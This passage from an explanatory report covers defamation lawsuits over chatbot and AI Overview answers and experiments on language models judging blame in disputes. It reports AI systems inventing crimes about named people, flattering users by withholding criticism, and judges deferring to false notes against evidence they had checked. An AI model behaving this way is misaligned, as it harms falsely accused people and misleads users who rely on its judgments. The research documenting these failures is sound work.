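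| Robby Starbuck, Google's chatbots | Accused of rape, convicted of assault | Invention | Several people, according to him | Dismissal refused, July 2026 |
| Keene, AI Overview | Murdered three women | Merging | Family, friends and acquaintances | Partly allowed to proceed, September 2026 |

The two mechanisms need different checks. To catch invented claims, a system can confirm that a cited page exists and contains the statement. That would also have caught Keene's life sentence, since Wikipedia did not attribute it to him. It would not have helped MacIsaac, because the convictions were probably on the page. For him, the system needed to compare details such as the age, home town or occupation of the man in the articles with those of the man in the query, and leave the crime out if they did not match.

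### Who publishes an AI answer?

A defamation claim needs a publisher and at least one reader other than the person defamed. In or shortly before June 2026, a German court named Google as the publisher of its AI Overviews.

The Regional Court in Munich temporarily barred Google from spreading false claims about two local publishers, according to UTS (2026), an Australian university. Google's autocomplete had suggested adding the word "scam" to the companies' names, and users who accepted the suggestion got a summary linking the publishers to fraud. The court found that the system had confused them with other companies. According to Security Management, the court also held that free speech protection for a person's opinions does not extend to an algorithm's statements. Google said it would appeal.

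No American court has settled whether an AI answer can be defamatory in these cases. Starbuck, a conservative activist, sued Google in Delaware over 22 statements, and Google assumed for the sake of argument that an AI answer can be defamatory. In *Starbuck v. Google LLC*, Adams (2026) refused to dismiss the lawsuit but expressly took no position on that question. Her ruling concerns what a plaintiff must allege at the start of a case, when a Delaware judge must accept the alleged facts and ask only whether the plaintiff could possibly win.

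In a defamation claim over a chatbot's answer, proving that someone other than the claimant read it can be harder than identifying its publisher. Courts presume that somebody read a newspaper, which is printed in thousands of identical copies, but a chatbot writes an answer for one user, who may not save or remember it. Holmen would have had trouble suing for defamation if he was the only person who saw the answer about him. A data protection complaint avoids this problem because the accuracy rule does not depend on publication.

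Starbuck did not name anyone who had read the statements, but he alleged that his children and colleagues had seen them and that two strangers had asked him about things they had learned from Google's AI. He also alleged that the AI had generated a statement that it had given false information about him to 2,843,917 users. Google objected that he could not claim its AI habitually produced falsehoods and then rely on that statement. Adams answered that the statement might be true, and that she could not assume otherwise before the two sides had exchanged evidence.

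Google's argument is stronger on the facts. A chatbot does not normally have access to other users' conversations, and a model that invents criminal records can just as easily invent a count of the people who read them, so the precise figure is probably fabricated too. Google's logs could show how many users received each statement, and the lawsuit may force the company to search them.

### Whether a warning helps

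A statement can defame only if a reasonable reader would take it as fact. Google and OpenAI both argue that their warnings keep reasonable readers from taking AI output as fact, and this argument has succeeded once.

Walters, a radio host, sued OpenAI in Georgia after ChatGPT falsely described him as an embezzler. The only reader of the false claim was Fred Riehl, a journalist who had asked ChatGPT about a court document, according to *Court Lets First AI Libel Case Go Forward*, a post on the law professors' blog The Volokh Conspiracy. The judge let the case proceed but ruled for OpenAI in May 2025, after both sides had gathered evidence. Riehl knew from experience that ChatGPT could produce fiction. He had accepted terms warning him of incorrect output and seen several more warnings, and some of the answers stated that ChatGPT could not provide what he wanted. He did not believe the story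 or publish it.

Google relied on this ruling in Keene's lawsuit, which had moved from Illinois state court to federal court. In a brief that the legal news service Mealey's summarised in *Google* (2026), it argued that ordinary users, having seen the disclaimers, would not believe that an Overview conveyed facts. Judge Thomas Durkin rejected the comparison on 14 September 2026. Reason's *Federal Court Allows Libel-by-AI Claim* (2026) reproduces much of the decision. Durkin reasoned that Riehl had asked a chatbot to do a piece of work, whereas a person who types "Jimmy Keene net worth" into a search engine wants information. Google describes search as connecting users to "relevant and reliable information".

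Durkin did not decide whether a prominent disclaimer would have protected Google, because Keene's lawyer had run test searches and reported seeing none. Nor did Adams, who had no evidence of which warnings Starbuck's readers saw. If Google later proves in either case that it showed a clear warning, the court may give that warning more weight.

A general warning still does little for the person accused. "AI may make mistakes" applies equally to a correct birthday and an invented murder, so it doesn't help readers decide which to doubt. If the Sipekne'katik community saw such a warning, it cancelled the concert anyway. A warning about the specific claim, such as "these articles may concern another person of this name", would be more useful, but a system that could write it could also leave the claim out.

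Google also argued that users could check the linked sources. Durkin replied that many readers will not, because a citation makes a statement look verified. Checking would have exposed the error about Keene, since the Wikipedia page contradicted it. But when an Overview merges two people's records, the links may reinforce the error. A reader who followed one from MacIsaac's Overview could have found a genuine report about a different MacIsaac who was convicted of sex offences.

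### Fault when no human wrote the sentence

In the United States, the degree of fault a defamation plaintiff must prove depends on how well known they are. A private person generally has to show negligence, meaning that the publisher failed to take reasonable care. A public figure has to show "actual malice", meaning that the publisher knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. The term has little to do with spite. The Supreme Court set the actual malice standard in 1964 to protect the press, and plaintiffs must meet it with clear and convincing evidence.

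Both standards assume that somebody considered the sentence before publishing it. A company's knowledge counts only if the people responsible for the publication had it, but nobody at Google or OpenAI read these sentences before users did. Walters argued that OpenAI had marketed ChatGPT as a research tool while knowing that it made things up. The judge held that this was not enough, because Walters had no evidence that anyone at the company could have known this answer would probably be false. She also rejected the argument that releasing an error-prone system is negligent in itself, since that would make a company liable for every mistake, however careful it had been.

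If this reasoning prevails, people will often have no remedy for the first false answer about them. A complaint changes this, because the company then knows about the error. Starbuck began complaining publicly to Google in December 2023. Two months later, the employee who corresponded with him wrote that she had been unable to help and had resigned. His lawyers sent notices to Google's legal department on 31 July and 12 August 2025. All 22 statements in his lawsuit came after the second notice, between 14 August and 17 October.

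In a public reply quoted in PPC Land, Google said the complaints mostly concerned errors by Bard, its earlier chatbot, that it had "addressed in 2023". The dates in the lawsuit do not fit that account. But Adams had not seen the notices, so she did not know which false statements they identified, and Starbuck will have to prove that the notices reached somebody responsible. He also alleges that Google deliberately engineered the AI to damage its political opponents. His evidence is another chatbot-generated confession, which is as weak as the first. Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck’s AI Defamation Suit* (2026) quotes Adams calling the theory "sensational", though she declined to dismiss it so early in the case.

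Keene has the clearest record of warnings. He complained twice in May 2025 and again after 27 June, and he says Google apologised each time and blamed its AI. Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026) reports from his amended complaint, filed on 14 October, that the claim of a life sentence in Butner reappeared in June 2026. Later Overviews allegedly called him a "successful drug/gun dealer" and a "former drug-dealing kingpin". Google had not yet responded to these allegations. Keene must prove actual malice because he is a public figure on this subject. An apology followed by a year of similar errors is better evidence of malice than anything Walters had.

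The repeated errors also show why a complaint about an AI answer differs from a complaint about an article. An editor can correct an article once, but an Overview is generated anew each time, so deleting one sentence does not stop the system from repeating the same confusion in response to a slightly different search. Keene's case will probably depend on whether it is reckless to leave the cause in place after correcting the wording.

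### What a private person has to prove

An American in MacIsaac's position who was not famous, and so did not face the higher standard for public figures, would find some elements of defamation much easier to prove than others. An invented conviction is usually easy to disprove. A plaintiff named in the answer can normally show that it is about them, even if the underlying record belongs to a stranger.

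Carelessness is much harder to show. The plaintiff needs to know what checks the company ran and what a reasonable company would have run, and the company holds that evidence. An earlier complaint helps, but most people first learn of a false answer after it has harmed them.

The proof of harm that a plaintiff needs depends on the state. Delaware does not require proof of financial loss for some kinds of defamatory statement. Tennessee, where Starbuck lives, always requires proof of harm, but it accepts humiliation or emotional distress as well as lost money, and Adams found Starbuck's fear of violent attack sufficient for now. Financial loss is easier to show for a business that loses customers than for a job applicant whom an employer rejects without explanation. Quinn Emanuel, a law firm, describes a lawsuit by Wolf River Electric, a Minnesota solar company, over an Overview that falsely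 stated that the state's attorney general had sued it. Customers cancelled contracts, and the company is seeking more than $100 million.

MacIsaac would have had an easier case under Canadian law. The Supreme Court of Canada explained in *Grant v. Torstar* (2009) that a plaintiff needs to prove only that the words were defamatory, that they referred to the plaintiff and that someone else received them. The law then presumes falsity and damage, does not require proof of negligence, and leaves the publisher to establish a defence. MacIsaac seemed to have all three elements, including a reader who had acted on the words, so his withdrawal deprived others of a promising test case.

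### The dispute over Section 230

Since 1996, Section 230 of the US Communications Decency Act has protected websites by providing that a service is not the publisher or speaker of information that comes from "another information content provider". *Are AI Overviews Creating New Risk of Libel for Search Engines?* (2024) explains that if a blogger calls someone a thief, that person can sue the blogger but not the search engine that links to the blog.

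Section 230 protects companies only for other people's information, and it counts anyone responsible even in part for creating information as its provider. An AI company can argue that its summary condenses what others have published, much as search engines have long shown extracts from web pages. Opponents answer that the system writes new sentences. Gray and Block (2024) observe in *Beyond the Search Bar* that chatbots blur the line between a search engine, which points to content, and a creator of content. At a Supreme Court hearing in 2023, Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested that AI-generated text goes beyond selecting or digesting other people's material and would not be protected. Ron Wyden and Chris Cox, who wrote Section 230, have also said that it does not cover generative AI, though courts interpret the statute's words and need not follow their later views.

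Courts might reasonably treat different answers differently:

- If an Overview accurately repeats an accusation from a blog, the blogger provided the information, and the argument for protection is strong.
- If a chatbot invents a murder, nobody else provided anything, and the argument is very weak.
- If a system merges two people's records, others provided every fragment, but only the AI provided the false connection between them.

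Section 230 protects search engines partly because victims can still sue whoever made the false statement. The journalists who reported the Newfoundland convictions made no false statement, so MacIsaac would have had nobody to sue if Section 230 protected Google. The law's purpose therefore seems a good reason to treat the merging as the system's own creation.

Google did not rely on Section 230 when it asked Adams to dismiss Starbuck's lawsuit, arguing instead about publication, actual malice and damages. This suggests that the company doubted Section 230 would protect it, though it is not a concession. The American law firm Katten's *Kattison Avenue Newsletter* (2026) discusses *Bouck*, a case about advertising on social media, in which a court allowed claims to proceed on the theory that a platform's generative AI tools can make it a creator of unlawful content. The court made no findings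 of fact, its decision does not bind other courts, and an appeal court may disagree.

### The companies' defence

The companies also argue that such errors are rare and hard to prevent. Google said after the Munich ruling that the "overwhelming majority" of Overviews are accurate and designed to reflect what is on the web. OpenAI persuaded the Georgia court that it had worked to reduce errors and had warned users about the rest. It would be unfair to hold a company responsible for every strange sentence a determined user can get out of a chatbot, and Google suspects that Starbuck obtained its AI's apparent confessions this way.

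People benefit from quick answers, and a rule that punished every mistake might lead companies to stop answering questions about people, including questions about a dangerous person's actual criminal convictions.

Even a low error rate can hurt many people. If a search engine wrote 100 million answers a day about named people, and one in a million falsely accused someone of a crime, 100 false accusations would appear every day.

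Suppose also that only 1% of the answers mention a crime. The company could run a second check on those million answers alone. If the check caught 90% of the false accusations, 10 a day would remain. If it also wrongly blocked 5% of the true statements, it would suppress about 50,000 of them a day. That would be a real loss, but users could still read about the crimes on the underlying pages. All these figures are invented, and the actual ones would matter in a negligence case. A company that knew its error rate and declined a cheap check would look careless, unless it had tested the check and found it useless.

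### AI gossip

Krueger and Osler, who described the chatbots' hostility to Kevin Roose, call some of what these systems produce "gossip." In their account, gossip requires a speaker to tell a listener something unflattering about an absent person that goes beyond common knowledge. They argue that a chatbot can be the speaker even though it neither knows nor intends anything.

"AI Gossip" distinguishes gossip from a chatbot to a user from gossip between chatbots, where one system's output enters the material that another learns from or searches, and treats the second kind as more dangerous. People who gossip have some reason to hold back, since they may meet the person they are talking about and can become known for exaggerating. Nothing similar restrains a claim that passes between machines, and it can become more extreme without any human noticing.

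The idea of chatbot gossip is most useful for describing a harm in which others think less of someone who doesn't know why. It also covers statements that defamation law misses. A chatbot that calls a journalist manipulative has probably expressed an opinion, for which nobody can sue. One objection is that people gossip for a purpose, such as bonding with a friend or warning one, and that the word makes a product sound like a person and draws attention away from its maker. The idea also fits MacIsaac's case less well, because listeners know that gossip is unreliable, while a list of convictions reads like an official record, and the First Nation treated it as one.

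### What libel and data protection law can repair

Binns and Edwards consider libel law a possible remedy but not a good one. It varies by jurisdiction, so the same answer might be actionable in Canada but not in Georgia. It also focuses on compensating for past damage, while most victims mainly want the false statement to stop. Cases since their 2024 paper support their view. Walters lost, MacIsaac withdrew, and Starbuck and Keene have so far won only the right to continue their lawsuits. Keene had been suing for about a year when the latest false Overviews allegedly appeared.

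Binns and Edwards see more promise in data protection law, because it lets people demand the correction or erasure of personal data without proving fault or financial loss. But correcting a model is technically difficult. Its knowledge is spread over billions of numerical values, with no separate record for each person that an engineer could edit, and a false answer may not come from any stored fact. A company can block answers that contain a name, but this also blocks true statements and affects everyone who shares the name. Methods for making a model forget something without retraining it were still being researched when Binns and Edwards wrote.

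False records are harder to fix when a model invents them than when it merges information about different people. MacIsaac's false record apparently came from web pages that the system had retrieved, so Google could have kept those pages out of answers about him without changing the model. This would weaken any claim by Google that such an error can't be fixed.

Binns and Edwards doubt that individual remedies of either kind will be enough, since both depend on the victim discovering the statement and having time to fight it. They suggest treating false output more like pollution, which regulators limit at the source instead of waiting for each affected resident to sue. For criminal records, a regulator could require companies to measure and publish how often their systems accuse the wrong person. That would also protect people who never learn why a concert, a job or a flat fell through.

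## Tests of language models as judges of who is at fault

Even when an AI system has identified the right person and has an accurate account of what happened, it may still have to decide who was at fault. People already ask chatbots to do this in quarrels with partners, friends and colleagues. Most experiments test models' judgments of fault by changing a detail of a conflict that should not matter, such as someone's gender or the order of the arguments, and checking whether the verdict changes.

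### Swapping the genders

One of the largest of these experiments uses posts from r/AmItheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict they were in and other users vote on whether they behaved badly. Sharma, Gaikwad and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Show a 'Women-Are-Wonderful' Effect in Blame Attribution*, chose 11,270 posts that involved exactly one other person, stated both people's genders and had at least 70% agreement among voters. GPT-4o rewrote each post in four versions, one for each combination of male and female genders for the narrator and the other person, changing only the words that mark gender. Four models then judged whether the narrator was at fault.

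In one post, the narrator refused to move near a partner's university because the degree seemed unlikely to justify the extra rent and debt. All four models excused a man who wrote this about his boyfriend, but three of the four blamed him when the boyfriend was changed to a girlfriend.

| Model | Narrators blamed | Verdicts changed by a gender swap | Net change in women's favour | Odds of blame if the narrator is a woman | Odds of blame if the other party is a woman |
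|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 Distill | 4% | 6.3% | 1.7% | × 0.74 | × 3.5 |
| GPT-5 mini | 18% | 10.7% | 4.8% | × 0.65 | × 9.2 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 8% | 5.2% | 2.4% | × 0.48 | × 8.1 |
| Qwen 32B | 25% | 19.1% | 5.2% | × 0.91 | × 2.7 |

The net change is the verdicts that moved in a woman's favour minus those that moved in a man's. It is the best guide to how often the bias decides a case, because some verdicts change at random. When the models judged the same text five times, they gave their most common answer in 90% to 99% of runs.

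A ninefold rise in the odds can produce a net change of only 5% because the odds apply to each post separately. Multiplying the odds by 9.2 raises a 1% chance of blaming the narrator to about 8%, and a 50% chance to 90%. The bias therefore has little effect on clear cases and a large effect on borderline ones. Sharma and colleagues removed the most divisive posts by requiring 70% agreement, so the bias may decide more of the quarrels that people find hard to judge.

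Swapping one partner's gender also turns a same-sex couple into a different-sex couple, which could itself affect the verdict. Sharma and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis on 6,855 posts about friends, relatives and others who were not romantic partners. The effect was weaker in these posts, but the odds of blame were still 2.1 to 4.2 times higher when the other party was a woman. The leniency toward female narrators remained significant in three of the four models.

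When the models rated the other party on a ten-point scale, they rated women roughly a third to half a point more sympathetic, more reasonable and less responsible for the conflict than men who had done the same things. Verdicts often changed where these ratings changed, but this does not show that the ratings caused the verdicts.

A second experiment, *Harsher on Male?* (Si, Wang and colleagues, 2026), tested the advice models give instead of their verdicts. It used 1,298 scenarios in which the narrator has clearly done something wrong, such as diverting shared money, and asks whether the reaction was reasonable. Ten models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Pro, replied to a male and a female version of each, and another model scored the replies. In conflicts between partners, the models put the whole blame on male narrators 23 percentage points more often than on female narrators. GPT-5.4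 did so for 90% of men and 68% of women. In conflicts at work or among strangers, the average gap was 6 points.

In the scenarios about couples, the man had a girlfriend and the woman had a boyfriend, so both genders changed at once, while in the public scenarios only the narrator's gender changed. Much of the 23-point gap may therefore come from the gender of the person wronged, as the forum experiment would predict, although conflicts between partners may also differ from public ones in other ways.

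Replies that mention "your girlfriend" reveal the genders, so a scoring model with the same bias could exaggerate the gender gap in blame. To check for this, Si and colleagues had three people compare 200 pairs of replies without knowing the genders. The scoring model agreed 78% of the time with the majority of the three about who got the full blame. The gap shrank as the misconduct became more serious but did not disappear. In another test, on several versions of Alibaba's Qwen, neither larger models nor step-by-step reasoning closed the gap.

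In both experiments the person being judged tells the story, whereas in an accusation the accuser tells it and the accused is usually absent. If the effects carry over to accusations, a man accused by a woman would be judged more harshly than anyone else accused of the same act, but neither experiment tested this. The effect would also add to any bias in who gets reported, such as the customers' bias in rating workers.

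### Why a chatbot usually hears one side

Someone who asks a chatbot about a quarrel types in their own version, and the other person usually doesn't know about the conversation. Even an honest user leaves out whatever seemed unimportant, and can't describe what the other person was thinking or had been told. A mediator could phone the other side, but a chatbot generally has only what the user typed. It also replies to the person whose conduct it is judging, and developers train chatbots partly on which replies users prefer.

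Researchers call a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear sycophancy. Li, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses*, measured it by giving seven models the same 200 posts from r/AmItheAsshole. They first asked for an evaluation of "the narrator's actions", as if a stranger had written the post, and then sent the post as the user's own message. In one post, the narrator had concealed during jury duty that he knew the defendant from college and disliked him, and had pushed the jury toward a conviction. A model called this highly unethical and possibly illegal when evaluating a stranger, but told the user only that jurors should be impartial.

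When the narrator was the user, the share of criticisms that disappeared ranged from 28% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 46% for Llama 3.3. Shifts in the other direction were rare. The gap probably overstates sycophancy somewhat, because the first version asked for a judgment while the version with the user as narrator contained no instruction, and a reply that offered sympathy without a verdict counted as finding no fault.

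The test of emotional context avoids this problem because it compares two conversations in which the user tells the story. In one of them, a background instruction also said that the user had lately been feeling lonely, angry, happy or one of four other emotions. Mentioning loneliness raised the share of criticisms that models withheld by an average of 13 percentage points, distress by 10 and joy by 8, so almost any mention of feelings seems to make models gentler. Gemini 2.5 Flash changed most, by 17 to 25 points. Claude changed little in response to the background instruction, but withheld 16 points more criticism when the user wrote about being distressed.

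Giving a model the other side's account does not eliminate sycophancy. Christian and Mazor (2026), in *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, wrote 60 disputes about matters such as dirty dishes, an overhanging tree or an inheritance. Each had two accounts based on the same facts, one from each party. Each prompt contained both accounts in full, labelled "my side" and "their side", and asked the model to choose between them. They swapped the labels and the order of the accounts, so only those could explain a change in the model's choice.

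Christian and Mazor measured the logarithm of the odds between the answers "You" and "Them". Moving the label "my side" from one party to the other shifted this by an average of 9.3 for GPT-4.1 and 16.1 for Qwen2.5-7B, a small model. If GPT-4.1 would otherwise find a dispute evenly balanced, and each label accounts for half the shift, it would side with the user about 99% of the time, whichever side the user was on. Qwen favoured the user in all 60 disputes, while GPT-4.1 went against the user in a minority of them. Both models are old, and the size of the bias may well be different in current ones.

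### Who speaks first, and who speaks better

Position bias is a judge's tendency to favour a side because of the order in which the sides are presented. It matters for any tribunal that uses a model as its judge, as Objection does. Suttle and Lillis (2026), in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, tested for it using 15 appeals from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland in which the human judges had disagreed. Four models acted as advocates and wrote arguments for both sides. Twenty judge set-ups, some of which used the same model with different amounts of reasoning, then read the facts, the legal question and one argument for each party, and named a winner.

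Reversing the order of the parties and their arguments changed the winner in 11% of trials for Gemini 3.1 Pro, the lowest rate, and 58% for GPT-5 nano with minimal reasoning, the highest. A judge that picked at random would change its winner half the time. Only seven of the 20 set-ups significantly favoured one position, and five of those favoured the party that came second. GPT-5 nano chose the first party 51% of the time, so it looked balanced on average even though it changed its answer in most trials.

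Some of the changes are ordinary variation between runs. With no arguments at all, Gemini 3.1 Pro gave its usual answer 92% of the time. At that rate, two runs would differ up to 15% of the time (2 × 0.92 × 0.08), so the changes in 11% of Gemini's trials may be unrelated to order. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave its usual answer 97% of the time, which would explain changes in at most 6% of trials, but the winner it picked changed in 18%.

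These were hard points of law, not disputed facts. Every judge read the same agreed account of events, and competent human judges had disagreed about who should win. A changed winner therefore shows that the verdict is unstable, but not which answer was wrong. The figures don't measure how often order would sway a model deciding a disputed fact, such as whether a man took a ring.

The advocates' skill also affected the verdicts. Suttle and Lillis assigned advocates of different ability to the parties at random, so if a judge had decided only on the merits of the case, each advocate would have won half the time. Instead, the stronger advocate won 58% to 70% of trials on average, depending on the judge, and the strongest won 63% to 90% against the weakest. An accused person's right to answer is therefore worth less when the accuser has a better writer, human or artificial. A judge that is little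 affected by advocacy is not necessarily independent, however. GPT-5 nano with minimal reasoning was among the least affected judges, apparently because it could not tell a good argument from a bad one.

Another test resembles a user arguing with a chatbot. The models first ruled without being given any arguments, and then received an argument for the opposite result. Claude Sonnet 4.5, with the larger of two reasoning allowances, changed its ruling in 11% of cases when given only the argument, and in 55% when the conversation also included its earlier ruling and a user disputing it. GPT-5.1 changed its ruling less often when the conversation included these than when it was given only the argument. A user who disputes the first answer may therefore get a different verdict from one who accepts it, depending on the chatbot.

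### An earlier suspicion

In a complaints system, a case often arrives with a note attached, such as a risk flag or an earlier warning that nobody investigated. A judge that can check the evidence should be able to disregard a false note. In *Grounded but Not Immune*, Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026) tested this on models that judged whether another AI system had completed a task, such as moving records into a new database. These judges could run code, open files and search the database, and a separate automatic check determined the correct answer.

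Brown and colleagues recorded each judge's verdict without a note, then with one saying that a domain expert had already reviewed the work and reached the opposite conclusion. Across four judges and five sets of tasks, the judges reversed up to 40% of their correct verdicts after seeing the note. In one case, the judge confirmed that all 200 database rows had arrived but still failed the work. Judges also reversed about one in ten correct verdicts after a remark by someone who admitted to only skimming the work.

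In 67% of these errors for one Claude model and 75% for the other, the judge investigated, stated the right conclusion and then deferred to the note. Smaller models more often invented evidence or stopped investigating. The Claude models deferred slightly more often the longer they investigated, though this may be because harder cases took longer.

Notes that alleged failure did more damage than notes that alleged success in four of the five sets of tasks. If the same holds for people, an unfounded suspicion would be harder to dispel than an unfounded good reference. This is only a guess, because the cases concerned software, not anyone's conduct. But a judge can look up a definite answer in a database, and most quarrels offer nothing as reliable, so a note could well matter more there.

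### What people do with a machine's suspicion

A human reviewer is the usual safeguard against a bad machine verdict, but the verdict may change what the reviewer does. In *Lie detection algorithms disrupt the social dynamics of accusation behavior* (2024), von Schenk, Klockmann and colleagues had people write one true and one false statement about their weekend plans. They trained a classifier based on Google's language model BERT to tell the two apart, and it was right 67% of the time.

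Then 2,040 other people each read one statement and decided whether to accuse its author of lying. They knew that half of the statements were lies, earned £0.50 for a correct answer, and knew that the author could lose a bonus if accused. The researchers divided them at random into four equal groups:

| Group | Access to the lie detector | Accused the author | Correct judgments | Accusations that were correct |
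|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | None | 19% | 46% | 41% |
| Blocked | Could ask for a prediction but never got it | 23% | 48% | 47% |
| Forced | Everyone saw the prediction | 30% | 56% | 61% |
| Choice | Could buy a prediction for £0.05 | 32% | 51% | 51% |

Without the detector, people accused far fewer authors than had lied. In the Choice group, 31% asked for the detector's prediction. When the prediction was "lie", 85% of them accused the author, compared with 40% of people in the Forced group who saw the same prediction without asking. Overall, 58% of those who asked accused the author, compared with 20% of those who did not.

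The Blocked group tests whether people who seek out a lie detector are simply keener to accuse. In that group, people who asked for a prediction but did not receive one accused 28% of the time, compared with 21% for those who did not ask. The difference falls just short of statistical significance. The people who asked may already have been a little more suspicious, but most of the jump to 58% must come from the prediction itself.

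More accusations were not necessarily bad in this experiment, since half of the authors had lied and the Forced group judged more accurately than the Baseline group. They become dangerous when lies are rarer, because the detector flagged 81% of the lies but also 47% of the true statements. If only 100 of 1,000 statements were lies, it would flag 81 of them along with about 424 true ones, so only 16% of the flagged authors would be liars. Someone who followed its advice 85% of the time would mostly accuse honest people.

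von Schenk and colleagues tested low stakes, a single price and a detector that gave no reasons. A chatbot explains itself in fluent prose, which might make people trust a wrong verdict more, or might give them something to check. In either case, a reviewer who sees the evidence and records a view before seeing the machine's verdict would be a better safeguard than one who starts from the verdict.

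### Telling a model to be fair, and hiding what it should ignore

The simplest remedy for bias toward the user is to instruct the model against it, but this works unevenly. Christian and Mazor tested three instructions on their 60 disputes, telling models not to be sycophantic, to ignore which party was the user, or to answer as if they didn't know which party was the user. Qwen kept siding with the user under all three. The last two reduced GPT-4.1's bias without removing it, while the instruction not to be sycophantic made it significantly biased against the user.

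In a separate test, the same two models decided on matters such as loans and promotions for applicants of different races and genders. Telling the models to answer as if they did not know an applicant's race and gender moved their answers further from the ones they gave when they really did not know. For GPT-4.1, the average distance more than doubled.

Hiding which side was the user's worked much better. Christian and Mazor sent each dispute to a fresh copy of the model with the labels changed to ones such as "Person D's side" and "Person Q's side", then showed the copy's verdict to the original model. GPT-4.1 followed it 79% of the time and Qwen 85%. Both followed it more often when it favoured the user, so a smaller bias remained. A system could avoid this remaining bias by using the copy's verdict directly, since the copy doesn't know who the user is.

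Hiding facts properly takes care. When GPT-4.1 censored the text in the loan and promotion cases, it left in gendered pronouns 18% to 33% of the time, depending on the instruction. Some stories, such as a quarrel about a pregnancy, can't be made neutral at all. Christian and Mazor note that fairness sometimes requires knowing a fact instead of hiding it. When a model has only one person's story, concealing which party is the user doesn't supply the other person's account.

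To reduce position bias, a system could judge each case in both orders and rule only if the answers agree. Christian and Mazor averaged the results from the two orders when they measured sycophancy, and left correcting for order to future work. On Suttle and Lillis' hard appeals, the rule would have left between 11% and 58% of trials undecided and doubled the computation. An undecided result would at least show the parties that the model had no stable view. The same rule could apply to gender, with a model ruling only if its verdict stays the same when the genders are swapped.

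Brown and colleagues tested four defences against the misleading note, using Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the judge. The note always contradicted the judge's first verdict, so it was wrong only when that verdict was right.

| Defence | Correct verdicts the note overturned | Wrong verdicts the note corrected |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18% | 30% |
| One line warning that earlier reviews may be unreliable | 5% | 12% |
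| Written guidance distilled from the judge's past runs | 8% | 13% |
| Requirement to cite evidence for each criterion | 16% | 19% |
| Second pass that checks whether a failing verdict cites a specific failure | 16% | 29% |

Here an instruction did help, though Brown and colleagues wrote the one-line warning knowing exactly what kind of note the judge would see. The warning's value depends on how accurate the judge is without the note. If a judge is right in 80 cases out of 100, the note alone makes about 14 correct verdicts wrong and corrects 6 wrong ones. With the warning, the note makes 4 correct verdicts wrong and corrects 2 or 3. If the judge is right only half the time, the note corrects more verdicts than it makes wrong, and the warning does harm. A system judging accusations could leave earlier suspicions out of its first judgment, then consider them along with the evidence behind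 them.

### What a correct verdict would be

The experiments on quarrels mostly measure whether a model is consistent, because nobody knows the correct answer. The forum's vote is the obvious standard for comparison, but voters on r/AmItheAsshole read only the narrator's version and could see the genders, so any bias they had affected the vote. Among the posts where Llama switched to blaming the narrator when the other party was a woman instead of a man, the forum had blamed the narrator in 44%, compared with 17% of the posts where Llama's verdict stayed the same. If the vote is right, Llama's mistake in those 44% was to excuse the narrator when the other party was a man. If the voters were also protective of women, Llama's mistake may have been to blame the narrator when the other party was a woman.

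A majority vote among models can't settle who is at fault. When Li and colleagues had models evaluate the same 200 posts, Claude Sonnet 4.5 found fault with 94% of the narrators and Qwen with 58%, so the two disagreed on more than a third of the posts.

Consistency alone does not show that a model judges fault well. A model that excused everyone would pass every swap test, and DeepSeek's model came fairly close to excusing everyone, blaming only 4% of narrators. Failing these tests is therefore a much stronger reason to reject a model as a judge than passing them is to keep considering it.

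Many personal disputes may inherently lack a true answer. In the essay *Community misconduct disputes are not about facts*, mingyuan claims that when a member of a social community is accused of misconduct, people argue about the character of the accused and the accuser and how much the matter should count, but rarely about what happened. In one example, a dozen people accused an organiser of violating basic decency, and his defenders replied that the community could not do without him. Because the decision is about a whole person, accusers have reason to exaggerate, the accused have reason to fight every accusation, and people with smaller complaints may stay silent to avoid ruining someone's life.

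A reader who commented on *Community misconduct disputes are not about facts* reviewed about six disputes and found that none had depended on facts. But the reader thought the essay had merged praise for an accused person's good works, which is a distraction, with questions about their intent, which bear on what they did and may do again. Other readers replied that criminal trials also involve attacks on character, though one former defendant said the judge in his case had ignored them.

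The essay describes one person's experience of a certain kind of community, and it fits the forum's quarrels better than it fits many accusations. When a passenger reports an assault and the driver denies it, there is a true answer, even if nobody can establish it. None of the experiments on quarrels or appeals tested whether a model could decide which account was true. Even the 60 disputes with two accounts gave both parties the same facts.

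A system that judges accusations should therefore separate questions of fact, such as whether a man entered a locked room, from questions of value, such as whether entering was a serious wrong. Models disagree with one another on questions of value, and contradict themselves when someone's gender changes. A system could report what both sides accept, what they dispute and what evidence bears on each disputed point, and leave the questions of value to people accountable to the community concerned.

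## Objection: a private AI tribunal for disputed claims

Objection, a startup that launched on 15 April 2026, sold rulings on disputed facts, a kind of decision that the experiments on quarrels and appeals did not test. For $2,000 or more, a customer could challenge a statement in an article, a social media post or a speech. Human investigators gathered evidence, a jury of language models ruled on whether the statement was true, and the company published the finding. The ruling also changed the Honor Index, a credibility score for whoever had made the statement.

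The founder, Aron D'Souza, is the lawyer who led the lawsuit that bankrupted the gossip site Gawker. The billionaire Peter Thiel, whom Gawker had outed as gay, secretly paid $10 million for that lawsuit and later invested in Objection.

Objection tried the accuser rather than the accused. Most of its targets were journalists, who are accusers in the sense that they report other people's conduct. But any identifiable person could use Objection to challenge a statement made to the public or to a third party. If a woman had described a man as violent on Tea, he could have had her tried through Objection, provided he knew who she was.

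### From a complaint to a verdict

The company's help pages describe six stages.

1. The customer, whom the company calls the objector, picks a statement and explains what they think it alleges. They need not be the person it concerns, and under the definitions in Objection's *Glossary* they need not submit any evidence.
2. The company notifies the author, who has 24 hours to respond before the case continues without them. The author can defend the statement or offer a retraction, correction or apology, which the objector may refuse.
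3. Investigators apply for the case and collect documents, records and testimony.
4. Models from xAI, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Mistral read the file. Some argue for each side, some look for flaws, and others decide.
5. The verdict is "true", "false" or "insufficient evidence". The author bears the burden of proof, and 51% confidence in one side's version is enough.
6. The company publishes the verdict and the file, and updates the author's Honor Index.

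In its launch announcement, Objection promised to finish all this in 72 hours. A customer who paid more got better investigators and a service that automatically answered social media posts about the customer with details of the case. Objection's *Understanding Pricing and How Costs Are Calculated* lists three fixed prices:

| Price | Investigators | Automatic replies |
|---|---|---|
| $2,500 | Early in their careers | None |
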